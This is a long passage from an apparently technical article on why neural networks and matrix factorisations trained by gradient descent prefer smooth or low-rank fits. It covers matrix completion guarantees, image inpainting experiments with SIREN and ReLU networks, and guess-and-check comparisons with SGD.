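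The same difference appears when a whole row is missing. In a factorisation, the weights for that row receive no gradient and keep their tiny starting values, so the row stays almost black. A coordinate network fills it in from the rows above and below.

A depth-2 factorisation and a ReLU coordinate network can also learn the parts of an image in different orders. In the image cos(x − y) + 3 cos(9(x − y)), where x and y each cover one full turn, each wave contributes two equal singular values proportional to its amplitude. If all pixels are known, the factorisation learns the nine-cycle wave first, in about a third of the time it takes to learn the one-cycle wave. The coordinate network should start with the one-cycle wave, as in the ten-wave experiment of Rahaman and colleagues. In photographs, the low frequencies are usually also the strongest, so the two orders tend to agree.

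### Why smooth images have nearly low rank

If every column of an image contains only frequencies up to K, each column is a weighted sum of the same 2K + 1 columns: a constant, K sines and K cosines. The image's rank is therefore at most 2K + 1, however many pixels it has. So low frequencies imply low rank, but low rank doesn't imply low frequencies, since sin(25x) sin(25y) has rank 1 and a high frequency.

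Smooth functions that contain all frequencies have a similar property. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, explain it with a Taylor expansion in one variable:

$$f(x,y) \approx \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{1}{k!}\,\frac{\partial^k f}{\partial y^k}(x,0)\;y^k.$$

Each term is a function of x times a function of y, so K terms give a matrix of rank at most K. If no derivative exceeds M and y lies between −1 and 1, the error in any entry is at most 2M/K!, which shrinks very quickly as K grows.

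For example, if we sample e^(xy) on a grid with x and y between −1 and 1, eight terms of the expansion reproduce every entry to within 0.00003, whether the grid has a hundred points or a million. The ninth singular value is therefore less than 0.00003 times the first. The exact rank is still usually full, because the singular values shrink without reaching zero. For a function that oscillates quickly, such as cos(25xy), the expansion needs many more terms, because the bound on each term grows until about k = 25 before it shrinks.

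The argument does not depend on the order of the rows. Udell and Townsend give each row a hidden value α_i and each column a hidden value β_j, and set the table entry to f(α_i, β_j). A ratings table could arise this way, with viewers listed in arbitrary order and ratings that vary smoothly with unrecorded traits. Its low rank would then come from smoothness that is not visible in the table.

Udell and Townsend extend the result to hidden values with many dimensions, where the rank needed for a fixed error per entry grows only as the logarithm of the table's size. They conclude that low rank in film ratings doesn't imply that a few meaningful genres determine taste. *When big data actually are low-rank* (Budzinskiy, 2024) identifies several misconceptions about this many-dimensional claim. Udell and Townsend's bound also has large constants. For an arbitrary n-by-n matrix, with an error of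 up to a tenth of the largest singular value, it gives a rank below n only once n exceeds about 87,000. The one-variable expansion has neither problem.

### Four models on one pattern

Li and colleagues, who derived the wide-band limit for missing pixels, also compared both kinds of model on one synthetic image. They sampled the function

$$s(x,y) = \sin\!\Big(25\pi\,\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{3}\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\big)\Big)$$

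on a 256-by-256 grid with x and y between −1 and 1. The result is a set of rings, about 10 pixels apart at the centre and more than 100 pixels apart in the corners. They removed half of the pixels at random and fitted the rest with a single matrix, a product of three matrices, a ReLU network and a SIREN.

The ReLU network and the SIREN fitted the low frequencies first and the high ones gradually. In both networks and in the three-factor product, the effective rank of the fitted image rose gradually during training. The single matrix showed no such progression from simple to complex.

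Gradient flow explains the exception. If a single matrix starts at zero, its observed cells all approach their targets at the same relative speed and its missing cells stay at zero. Training therefore only raises the image's contrast, which doesn't affect its effective rank. The randomly placed missing cells also act like pixel noise, which spreads over nearly all the singular values.

The rise in effective rank may come from the coordinate networks learning low frequencies first, rather than from a preference for low rank itself. By the 2K + 1 bound, an image made of only a few low frequencies has low rank. Li and colleagues used one pattern with its rows in their natural order, so smoothness and low rank went together. Repeating the fit with shuffled rows would separate them, because the networks' curves should change while the factorisation's curve should stay the same.

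### Fixed speeds and growing speeds

The models also reach their simple early fits differently. In the kernel regime, the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) are fixed before training begins and determine how fast the model learns each pattern, whereas a factorisation learns a pattern faster as that pattern grows stronger.

| | Coordinate network in the kernel regime | Factorisation from a small start |
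|---|---|---|
| Source of the patterns | Positions of the observations | Values of the observations |
| Growth of one pattern | Fastest at the start, then slower | Almost none for a while, then fast |
| Effect of a target ten times as large | Same training time | Much shorter training time |

A depth-2 factorisation with all entries known illustrates the last row. A singular value that starts at 10⁻⁶ reaches half its final strength at t = 6.9 if that strength is 1, and at t = 0.81 if it is 10. In the kernel regime, the two times are equal. Coordinate networks of ordinary size fall between the two columns because their kernels change during training.

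McGinnis, Hölzl and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Rank for High-Fidelity Implicit Neural Representations*, link frequency and rank more directly, proposing that ReLU coordinate networks miss high frequencies because the rank of their layers falls during training. They mean the rank of the weights and activations, not of the output image, and measure it by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A pixel's position is two numbers, so the gradient for the first layer's weights has rank at most 2. Fourier features raise this limit by giving the layer many different inputs for each pixel.

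Two experiments tested whether keeping the rank inside a network high is enough for it to learn fine detail. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signals across a batch of inputs, kept the stable rank close to its starting value but improved the image only marginally. Pre-training that raised the rank of the last hidden layer gave a better image, even though the stable rank was lower than with batch normalisation. High rank alone is therefore not enough.

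### The main directions of the data

According to *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, spectral bias is one case of a wider bias towards the main directions in which the inputs vary. The simplest version is a single matrix that maps input vectors to output vectors. Ainslie and colleagues show that under gradient flow its error along the k-th principal direction of the inputs shrinks as

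$$e^{-\sigma_k^2 t},$$

where σ_k² is here the variance of the inputs in that direction.

When the inputs are sums of sine waves, the principal directions are the waves themselves. If the variance of wave k is 1/k⁴, the tenth wave takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first. If all waves have the same variance, the matrix learns them at the same speed. In experiments with equal variances, a deep linear network learned the solution of the Poisson equation to machine precision at every frequency. In this linear case, the preference for low frequencies comes entirely from the training inputs.

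A constructed example in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* reverses the usual order. It passes a one-dimensional position through random sine waves, as in Fourier features, but draws their frequencies around a value μ instead of around zero. With a standard deviation of s, the kernel's eigenvalue at frequency ω is then proportional to

$$e^{-(\omega-\mu)^2/(2s^2)} + e^{-(\omega+\mu)^2/(2s^2)}.$$

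At μ = 0 this gives the usual preference for low frequencies. With μ = 10 and s = 4, the network learns frequency 10 about ten times as fast as frequency 1.

In this example, the kernel's eigenvectors are still sine and cosine waves, but with clustered data the preferred patterns need not be waves at all. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained on a mixture of clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles and cluster k holds a share π_k of the data, its direction has the eigenvalue

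$$\lambda_k = v + \pi_k\,\|\mu_k\|^2,$$

where v is the average variance within clusters and μ_k is the cluster's centre. With shares of 95% and 5%, centres at distance 1 from the origin and v = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15. The network learns the large cluster's direction seven times as fast. The imbalance also survives training, with final weights of 0.90 and 0.33 on the two directions. Lim and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers rely on a common background instead of the object.

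The wider claim has limits. The proof in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* assumes that the width goes to infinity before the depth does, that the starting weights are specially scaled, and that the kernel is fixed. It covers bounded activations such as sine and tanh, but not ReLU. Ainslie and colleagues found that non-linear networks still had some error in slow directions when all input waves had equal variance, so the inputs do not explain everything.

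The account doesn't explain the low-rank bias of matrix factorisation either. Viewed as a linear network, a factorisation takes a one-hot column number as its input. If the observed cells are spread evenly over the columns, no input direction has more variance than another, so the order of learning comes from the observed values rather than the inputs.

### Rank for tensors and non-linear networks

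A tensor with three axes could hold ratings by viewer, film and month. A component is the product of one list of scores per axis, and a tensor's rank is the smallest number of components that add up to it. Razin and Cohen found experimentally that gradient descent from small initial values tends to fill in a tensor's missing entries so that the result has low rank, as it does with matrices.

Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, explained the result. For a tensor with N axes and balanced starting weights, the size c_r of component r obeys

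$$\frac{dc_r}{dt} = N\,c_r^{\,2-2/N}\,\gamma_r,$$

where γ_r is the component's alignment with the negative gradient. This is the singular-value equation with the number of axes in place of the depth. They also proved that training follows the path of a rank-one tensor for as long as one likes if the start is small enough. The proof requires one component to start sufficiently larger than the rest, and a loss that grows only linearly for large errors.

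In one experiment, 8,000 of the 10,000 entries of a 10-by-10-by-10-by-10 tensor of rank 5 were hidden, and a model with 1,000 components was fitted to the rest. When the components started small enough, only five grew noticeably, and the result matched the hidden entries closely.

A factorised tensor is also a non-linear neural network. Each axis is one input variable, and each hidden unit multiplies together one learned number per input. The parity function, on which a smooth fit fails, has tensor rank 1 because it is the product of its inputs. Low rank alone doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the parity function from a few examples, since the theorem doesn't establish whether the rank-one path ends at the right tensor.

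Razin and colleagues also asked whether real data has low tensor rank. They reduced MNIST images to black and white, which makes a classifier a tensor with 784 axes of length 2. Rank-1 predictors could separate one digit from the others accurately but fitted shuffled labels hardly better than a constant guess. The researchers searched directly for the best predictor of each rank, so the result concerns the data and not what gradient descent would find.

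Deep convolutional networks with similar multiplications correspond to a tensor factorisation with several levels. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same slow-then-fast growth in the components at each level. Position matters again in these networks, since Razin shows that low rank implies weak dependence between distant parts of the input. He uses this result to design a penalty that helps convolutional networks on tasks with long-range dependencies.

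## Which missing data can be recovered?

A preference for low-rank or smooth fits recovers missing values only if the true data has that structure and only one such fit matches the observations. For matrices, a rough first check is to compare the number of observations with the number of free numbers, described in the first section. A d-by-d matrix of rank r has 2rd − r² free numbers, or 975 for d = 100 and r = 5. These are the rd entries of r columns that can contain anything, plus r weights for each of the other d − r columns, which are weighted sums of those r columns. If there are fewer observations than free numbers, no algorithm can recover the matrix, according to the survey *Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2019).

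### Why the count is only a lower guide

A partially observed matrix can have more than one low-rank completion even when there are as many observations as free numbers. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix of rank 1 has two free numbers. If its observed diagonal entries are 4 and 9, the off-diagonal entry can be 6 or −6, because both give rank 1. *Maximum likelihood thresholds via graph rigidity* (2021) therefore distinguishes sampling patterns that allow finitely many completions from those that allow only one.

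The positions of the observations matter too. In a rank-1 matrix, each entry is a row score times a column score. Candès and Recht pointed out that no method can guess the score of a row with no observations. In a matrix of rank r, each row has r scores, so it needs at least r observations. If 975 observations fall at random in a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5, on average about three rows and three columns will have fewer than five, which leaves some of their missing entries undetermined. With 2,000 observations, the chance that even one row or column has fewer than five is below one in a thousand. For large matrices, *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) estimates that about N log N random observations are needed just to avoid empty rows and columns, where N is the size of the matrix.

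The MovieLens table from the first section passes the simple count for any rank up to 110, because its 32 million ratings exceed the number of free numbers in a table of that size and rank. But the publisher guarantees only 20 ratings per viewer, so if the true rank is above 20, some viewers may have too few ratings to determine their scores. Viewers also choose which films to rate, whereas most recovery theorems assume that the observed positions are random.

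A matrix can also hide its content in a few cells. Candès and Recht's example has a 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is 1, yet someone who sees a random 90% of the entries will see only zeros 10% of the time. To exclude such cases, they defined the coherence of the column patterns as

$$\mu = \frac{d}{r}\,\max_i \|P e_i\|^2,$$

where P projects onto the space spanned by the r column patterns and e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Coherence is 1 if every row has an equal share in the patterns, and it reaches d/r if one pattern lies entirely in a single row. The row patterns have a coherence of their own, which must also be low.

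For random positions and low coherence, Candès and Recht proved that the fit with the smallest nuclear norm is very likely to be the true matrix once there are about d^1.2 r log d observations, provided the rank is not too large. *Matrix Completion With Noise* (2009) lowers this to the number of free numbers times a few logarithmic factors, under a stronger condition on coherence. Some of that excess is unavoidable. In *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009), Candès and Tao proved a lower limit for any method, which *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (2013) gives as a sampling rate of

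$$p = \frac{\mu\, r \log(2d)}{2d}.$$

Below this rate, with probability at least one quarter, infinitely many matrices of the same rank and coherence fit the observations. For a 100-by-100 matrix with the lowest possible coherence, the limit is 1,325 observed entries at rank 5 and 2,649 at rank 10, compared with 975 and 1,900 degrees of freedom. Below this limit, even a training procedure that always found the lowest rank could return the wrong matrix.

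### Guarantees for gradient descent

The theorems on nuclear-norm minimisation apply to a method whose objective explicitly favours low-rank matrices. For gradient descent without a penalty, the theorem of Li, Ma and Zhang covers matrix sensing but not matrix completion. Earlier proofs for completion either assumed that gradient descent starts near the true matrix and that the matrix's rank is known, or covered only rank-1 matrices.

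Ma and Fattahi (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion*, removed these restrictions for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. Their model is UUᵀ, where U has any number of columns from r up to d. They assumed that each entry is observed independently with probability p, that coherence is low, and that training starts at scale α in a direction that overlaps with the true patterns. A random Gaussian start satisfies this last condition with very high probability if U has at least d/2 columns. Suppose that

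$$p \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\kappa^6\mu^4 r^9\,\log^6(1/\alpha)\,\log^2 d}{d},$$

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value and C is a constant. Then, with high probability, gradient descent reaches a matrix whose total error is at most proportional to α. Halving the starting scale halves this bound. The number of columns in U appears in neither the condition nor the bound, so extra columns do no harm.

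The ninth power of the rank makes the condition very strict. Ma and Fattahi illustrated the theorem with a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 3, for which r⁹/d is about 197, while p can't exceed 1. Unless the constant is tiny, the theorem doesn't cover that experiment. Gradient descent still behaved as the theorem describes, because with more columns than necessary, a smaller initialization and a higher sampling rate both reduced the final error. The proof covers only two factors, so it doesn't show whether greater depth reduces the number of observations needed.

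A more recent result includes noise but returns to matrix sensing. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, studied a d₁-by-d₂ matrix written as a product of two factors with k columns each. They added a penalty that keeps the factors balanced and started training close to the true matrix. With n noisy observations and step size h, the largest singular value of the error after t steps is, up to a constant, at most

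$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{ht+1/\sigma_r},\;\; \kappa\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{d_1+d_2}{n}}\right\},$$

where s is the noise level and σ_r the smallest non-zero singular value of the true matrix. The first term shrinks with training, and the second is a floor set by the noise. Unlike Ma and Fattahi's condition, theirs depends on the width of the factors, since n must be at least of order κ²(d₁ + d₂)k². For full-size factors of a d-by-d matrix, that is about 2d³ observations, more than the matrix has entries. The theorem therefore suits factors only slightly wider than the true rank.

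### Depth helps when observations are scarce

Arora and colleagues also measured accuracy at depths 2, 3 and 4 on the 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 described earlier. They built the matrices from random Gaussian factors, varied the number of observed entries in steps of 250, and trained from three random starts each time. They calculated error as the size of the difference between the trained and true matrices, divided by the size of the true matrix.

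With few observations, factorisations of depth 3 and 4 had much lower errors than those of depth 2, but with many, the errors at all three depths were close to zero. The smallest-nuclear-norm solution was less accurate than the factorisations when data was scarce. In that comparison, depth 4 was indistinguishable from depth 3.

The choice of method matters only when the number of observations is intermediate. With fewer, many matrices of the right rank fit the data, and with more, methods with several different biases find the same matrix. Arora and colleagues chose a favourable setting, with exactly low-rank matrices, low coherence and entries observed at random positions. Their curves start at the smallest number of observations that gave stable results, so they don't show how the methods fail with less data.

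### A row with no observations

As the previous section noted, the weights for an empty row receive no gradient in a factorisation. This holds at any depth. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last factor W_L is G(W_{L−1}⋯W₁)ᵀ, where G again holds the errors in the observed cells and zeros elsewhere. If row i has no observations, row i of G is zero, so row i of this gradient is zero too. The same argument applies to an empty column and the first factor W₁.

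The predictions in the empty row change slightly because the other factors grow. In the rank-5 matrices of Arora and colleagues, the five singular values are around 100, so after successful training at depth 2 the other factor has five singular values of around 10. With starting weights of about 0.001, the predicted entries in an empty row are about 0.002 in size, whereas the true entries are about 2.2. At depth 3, the predictions are about 0.005. A film recommender built this way would predict almost zero on every film for a viewer with no ratings.

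A rectangular hole that leaves part of every row and column visible is less harmful. If the visible parts are A above left, B above right and C below left, and A is an invertible r-by-r matrix, the only rank-r completion puts CA⁻¹B in the hole. For the small ratings table from the first section, this gives 2 · 2 / 4 = 1. So a low-rank fit can fill a hole of any size if enough of each row and column is visible, although inverting A can amplify small errors in it.

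### Thinly sampled regions of a signal

In a signal, the counterpart of a sparse row is a region with few observations. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out how sampling density affects learning speed in a wide two-layer ReLU network with inputs on a circle. Let p(x) be the local density of observations, and assume that it is constant within each of several regions. The eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) then satisfy

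$$f''(x) = -\frac{p(x)}{\pi\lambda}\,f(x).$$

Where p is constant, the solutions are waves with k² = p/(πλ). A single eigenfunction therefore has a higher frequency where the data is denser. Conversely, a wave of frequency k in a region of density p corresponds to an eigenvalue proportional to p/k². Since learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue,

$$\text{time} \;\propto\; \frac{k^2}{p(x)}.$$

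Gradient descent takes about ten times longer to fit the same wave in a region sampled one-tenth as densely. After equal training time, the highest frequency it has fitted there is about 3.2 times lower than in the denser region.

Basri and colleagues tested this with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. In each region, training time grew as the square of the frequency. Denser regions converged faster, with speeds in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. For inputs on a sphere in d-dimensional space, they conjectured that training time is of order k^d/p(x), or k³/p(x) on an ordinary sphere. Their experiments on an ordinary sphere, with two halves of different density, gave speed ratios of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, where the conjecture predicts 2, 3 and 4. They attributed the shortfall to the experiments' sensitivity to sampling.

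Uneven sampling density also makes early stopping less useful against noise. In one example, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the low-frequency part of the target in the thinly sampled region. By then, it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in the dense region. If the high-frequency part had been noise, no single stopping time would have kept the signal in one region and left out the noise in the other.

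These times describe how quickly a network fits its observations, but not how accurately it fills a gap between them. In the gap p = 0, so the equation reduces to f″ = 0 and each eigenfunction crosses in a straight line, whatever the true signal does there.

Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022), in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, counteracted the slow fitting by weighting each observation in the loss. Observations get larger weights where data are sparser, because each one represents a larger part of the input space. They proved that learning then follows the theory for evenly spread data, apart from the error in approximating an integral by a weighted sum. By choosing other losses, they could also strengthen, weaken or reverse the preference for low frequencies.

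In the kernel regime, reweighting the observations only rescales each one's contribution to the gradient, so a fully trained network still ends at the minimum-norm fit. Reweighting changes the predictions in a gap only if training stops early.

### Holes in images

Li and colleagues, who derived the wide-band limit for missing pixels, also tested how the shape of the gaps affects image completion. They used 256-by-256 greyscale photographs and removed pixels at random, in patches or in the shape of a texture. Their basic model was a SIREN with five hidden layers of 256 units, trained with Adam.

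On a photograph of a baboon, the errors on the seen and unseen pixels fell together at first. Later in training, the error on the seen pixels kept falling while the error on the unseen pixels rose, for all three kinds of gap. No noise had been added to the pixels, so a more likely cause than fitting noise is that the fine detail the network added to match the seen pixels extended into the gaps, where it was wrong.

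Stopping earlier would have avoided some of this. One could choose when to stop by hiding some of the known pixels and measuring the error on them, as in validation. But if the hidden pixels are scattered among known ones, this measures the error in small gaps, and the best time to stop could be different for a large hole.

Li and colleagues then combined the kinds of gap in one mask and compared several models on five photographs. The scores below are in decibels (dB), and the last three columns add a penalty described in the next subsection:

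| Image | Deep factorisation | ReLU | SIREN | Factorisation with penalty | ReLU with penalty | SIREN with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baboon | 8.2 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 22.1 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Man | 8.4 | 22.2 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Barbara | 8.8 | 25.2 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 26.4 | 25.6 |
| Boats | 10.9 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| Cameraman | 6.9 | 25.7 | 23.9 | 24.5 | 25.8 | 25.7 |

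Without a penalty, the ReLU network beat SIREN on all five images, by 1.8 to 3.3 dB. ReLU coordinate networks are usually worse at fitting fine detail, but here their blur was an advantage. SIREN's frequency setting, ω₀, came from the original paper and was not tuned for these gaps. A lower value might have narrowed the difference.

Factorisation did far worse than either network. It scored 8.2 dB on the baboon, which corresponds to a typical error of 39% of the full brightness range. For comparison, turning half the pixels of a uniform mid-grey image black gives 9 dB. The factorisation may have left much of the missing area near its tiny starting values. That could explain the low scores, but they alone don't establish it.

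The models differ much less when the missing pixels are scattered. *Spectral Gating via Damped Oscillations for Adaptive Implicit Neural Representations*, the 2026 study that keeps a random 20% of the pixels, found that its own network, SIREN and FINER were within a fraction of a decibel of one another on most images. Networks with localised units but too little bandwidth did worse. Scattered pixels already fix the coarse structure, so the paper is partly right to describe the missing data as "spatially, not spectrally, incomplete". But a fifth of the pixels can't determine the strengths of all the waves in an image, so the network still has to estimate some of the fine detail.

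In another test, *FM-SIREN & FM-FINER* (2025) covers an image with text and trains the networks on the pixels still visible. Sine networks with more varied frequencies, chosen using the Nyquist limit, predicted the covered pixels better than the unmodified versions did. Letters are usually thin, so the covered pixels have known ones nearby. This result therefore doesn't imply success on a large hole, where adding high frequencies can make the predictions worse.

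### A learned similarity penalty

The penalty in the table encourages similar rows of an image to have similar values. For a completed image X with rows X_i, it is

$$R = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,\|X_i - X_j\|^2,$$

where A_ij says how similar rows i and j should be. A second penalty does the same for columns. Nobody knows the true similarities of an incomplete image, so Li and colleagues learned them during training. A small SIREN takes the position of a row and returns a list of numbers g_i, and the similarity is

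$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{g_i\cdot g_j}}{\sum_{k,l} e^{g_k\cdot g_l}}.$$

The similarities always add up to 1, so training can't remove the penalty by setting them all to zero.

With this penalty, the term ‖X_i − X_j‖² gives row i a gradient even when the row has no observations, and pulls it towards the rows it is supposed to resemble. Because g_i varies smoothly with position, neighbouring rows tend to have similar g and so similar A. The penalty therefore gives a factorisation information about position, which it otherwise lacks. This is probably why factorisation gained 13 to 18 dB from the penalty, while the ReLU network, which already uses position, gained at most 1.2 dB.

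Li and colleagues compared it with other penalties on a SIREN, testing each kind of gap separately. Total variation penalises differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and the weight penalty penalises large weights. A third alternative, from earlier work, learns a similarity for each pair of rows without the small network. These are averages over their four test images, in dB:

| Penalty | Random pixels | Patches | Texture-shaped gaps |
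|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.2 | 23.5 |
| Total variation | 27.3 | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Size of the weights | 27.2 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Similarity, learned pair by pair | 27.4 | 31.3 | 27.4 |
| Similarity, from the small network | 27.8 | 32.5 | 28.3 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the gaps cover different parts of the images. On random gaps, all the penalties performed about equally well. On patches, total variation did no better than no penalty, and the learned similarities scored several decibels higher. A penalty on neighbouring pixels can only extend the surroundings into a hole, while a learned similarity can copy structure from distant rows and columns.

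In the baboon experiment, the error on unseen pixels still rose late in training with total variation or the weight penalty, but with either form of learned similarity it kept falling along with the error on the seen pixels. The small network helped further because its similarities varied smoothly. When Li and colleagues kept a regularly spaced quarter of the pixels, similarities learned pair by pair changed abruptly at the unsampled rows.

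During training, the learned similarities first linked large blocks of rows, then smaller blocks, and finally mostly neighbouring rows. Freezing them after 3,000, 6,000 or 10,000 steps gave lower accuracy than learning them throughout. On 100 colour photographs with mixed gaps, the penalty raised SIREN's average score from 27.1 to 28.8 dB, a smaller gain than on most of the five greyscale images.

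### Penalties in matrix completion

A penalty can also bias the fit towards low rank when the model itself does not. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) fitted a single unfactorised 10-by-10 matrix to 70 observed entries of a rank-2 matrix, which has 36 free numbers. They used a nuclear-norm penalty of strength 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1. The error on the whole matrix fell much later than the training error, a delayed improvement called grokking.

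The delay occurs because the penalty is weak. Once the matrix fits the observations, the penalty lowers each unwanted singular value per step by roughly the step size times the penalty strength, which is 0.00001 here. An unwanted singular value of 1 therefore takes about 100,000 steps to disappear. A stronger penalty removes these values sooner but leaves a larger final error.

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared entries, doesn't recover an unfactorised matrix, because it shrinks each unobserved cell towards zero independently of the others. If these cells start with large values, their error drops abruptly as they shrink, which can look like learning, but they still end at zero. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding".

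Deeper linear models also recovered low-rank matrices without any penalty, as in the experiments of Arora and colleagues. With the number of observations held fixed, choosing better entries to observe shortened the delay considerably. Choosing which entries to measure may therefore help as much as changing the model.

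## Does the preference come from gradient descent or from the architecture?

Gradient descent from small weights tends to find smooth or low-rank fits, but it may not cause that preference. If most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, almost any method of finding one would give similar results. To separate the two explanations, researchers replace gradient descent with a search that doesn't favour any of these settings over the others.

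Guess and check draws all of a network's weights at random from a fixed distribution, the prior, and repeats until the network fits the training data. The volume of a set of weight settings is the probability that this procedure ends with a setting from that set. The volume hypothesis is that, among settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have much more volume than those that don't.

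Suppose we draw x and y from independent Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only the draws that satisfy the equation x + 2y = 5 from the first section. The average of the accepted draws is (1, 2), the point that gradient descent reaches from zero, but the draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.89 in x and 0.45 in y. If the only observation were x = 5, the accepted values of y would still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. So guess and check gives a sensible estimate of a missing value only if the prior links that value to the observed ones.

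### Random weights that happen to fit

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, by guess and check. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that fitted 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. These networks had about the same test accuracy as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few examples. This happened even though LeNet can fit all its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

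Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks only when they had similar training losses, computed after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. In the slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they noted that SGD would do "much much better" without this grouping, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses. Their comparison therefore doesn't test whether a typical random fit is as good as a typical trained one.

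Rahaman and colleagues tested frequency directly. They trained their ReLU network on a sum of waves with frequencies from 10 to 50, added a random change of fixed length to the trained weights, and measured how much of each wave was left. On average over 100 random changes, the network lost far more of the high-frequency waves than of the low-frequency ones.

The kink formula from the section on ReLU networks may explain why. Each kink's phase at frequency k is 2πk times its position, so moving a kink by 0.01 shifts its phase by 36° at frequency 10 and by 180° at frequency 50. A network therefore needs much more precise weights to produce fast waves, which suggests that networks whose outputs contain them occupy little of the weight space.

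Rahaman and colleagues also proved that if no weight exceeds a fixed size, the share of weight settings with a noticeable component above frequency k falls at least as fast as 1/k² for large k. But their proof applies only to frequencies so high that no allowed setting has such a component, so it doesn't show how fast the share shrinks at the frequencies a network can reach. Their experiment covered only weight settings near fits that gradient-based training had already found.

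Other researchers used methods from statistical physics to estimate how much volume different groups of weight settings occupy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied a small network that separates points on spirals. Among settings with zero training error, those occupying the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with network depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to several tasks. The high-volume settings generally generalized better than networks trained by SGD, particularly when the networks were narrow.

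### Why small networks fill so much of the weight space

Suppose a ReLU network with 5 units per layer fits the data. A network with 100 units per layer can compute the same function if we copy the narrow network into the first 5 units of each layer and give the other 95 units offsets so negative that they always output zero. The weights leaving those 95 units then have no effect, so 9,500 of the 10,000 weights between two hidden layers can take any value. Only the 500 weights leaving the active units and the 100 offsets matter. A function that needs all 100 units leaves far fewer weights free, so it fills far less of the volume of parameter space.

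*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) used this redundancy to prove that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data exactly typically generalise if a narrow network agrees with the labels. Its general result required weights from a finite set of values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the argument to continuous weights, where the weights that matter must lie in small intervals instead of taking exact values.

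The proof compares two probabilities. Let w be the width of the narrow network, W and D the width and depth of the large one, and 1/q the fraction of its range in which each constrained weight has to lie. The good fits then have a volume of at least about q^(−wWD). A function that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs matches n random observations with a probability of at most e^(−tn). The bad fits are therefore negligible once t exceeds roughly

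$$\frac{w\,W D\,\ln q}{n}.$$

This bound grows in proportion to W, whereas the number of weights grows as W², but the bound's constants are large. Suppose a narrow network of width 5 and depth 2 sits inside one of width 100 and depth 5, with a single input between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01. Even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, the bound is uninformative below about 117,000 observations. The large network has only about 40,700 weights, so it is not overparameterised at that sample size. With these settings, the bound is informative for overparameterised networks only when the large network's width is above roughly 300.

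Madhow and Wang also allowed some training labels to be wrong. The random network must then fit the wrong labels too, and their bound on its error against the true function gains a term proportional to W times the fraction of wrong labels. The theorems show that an architecture can favour simple functions without help from an optimiser, but they don't rule out an additional effect from gradient descent.

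### Guess and check against a well-tuned SGD

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights had lowered SGD's accuracy. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and weights drawn between −1 and 1 as before, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%.

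A network that starts with large weights produces large outputs, so as soon as it classifies its training images correctly, the loss is already low, the gradients are tiny, and SGD practically stops. Guess and check is unaffected because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change the predicted class. The starting scale changed accuracy by about 13 percentage points with the same architecture, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation. But it accounts for much of the result, since random guessing between two classes would give about 50%.

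Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. SGD keeps changing the weights after training error reaches zero because the classification loss continues to fall as the predictions become more confident. The final networks performed about as well as those trained from ordinary random weights.

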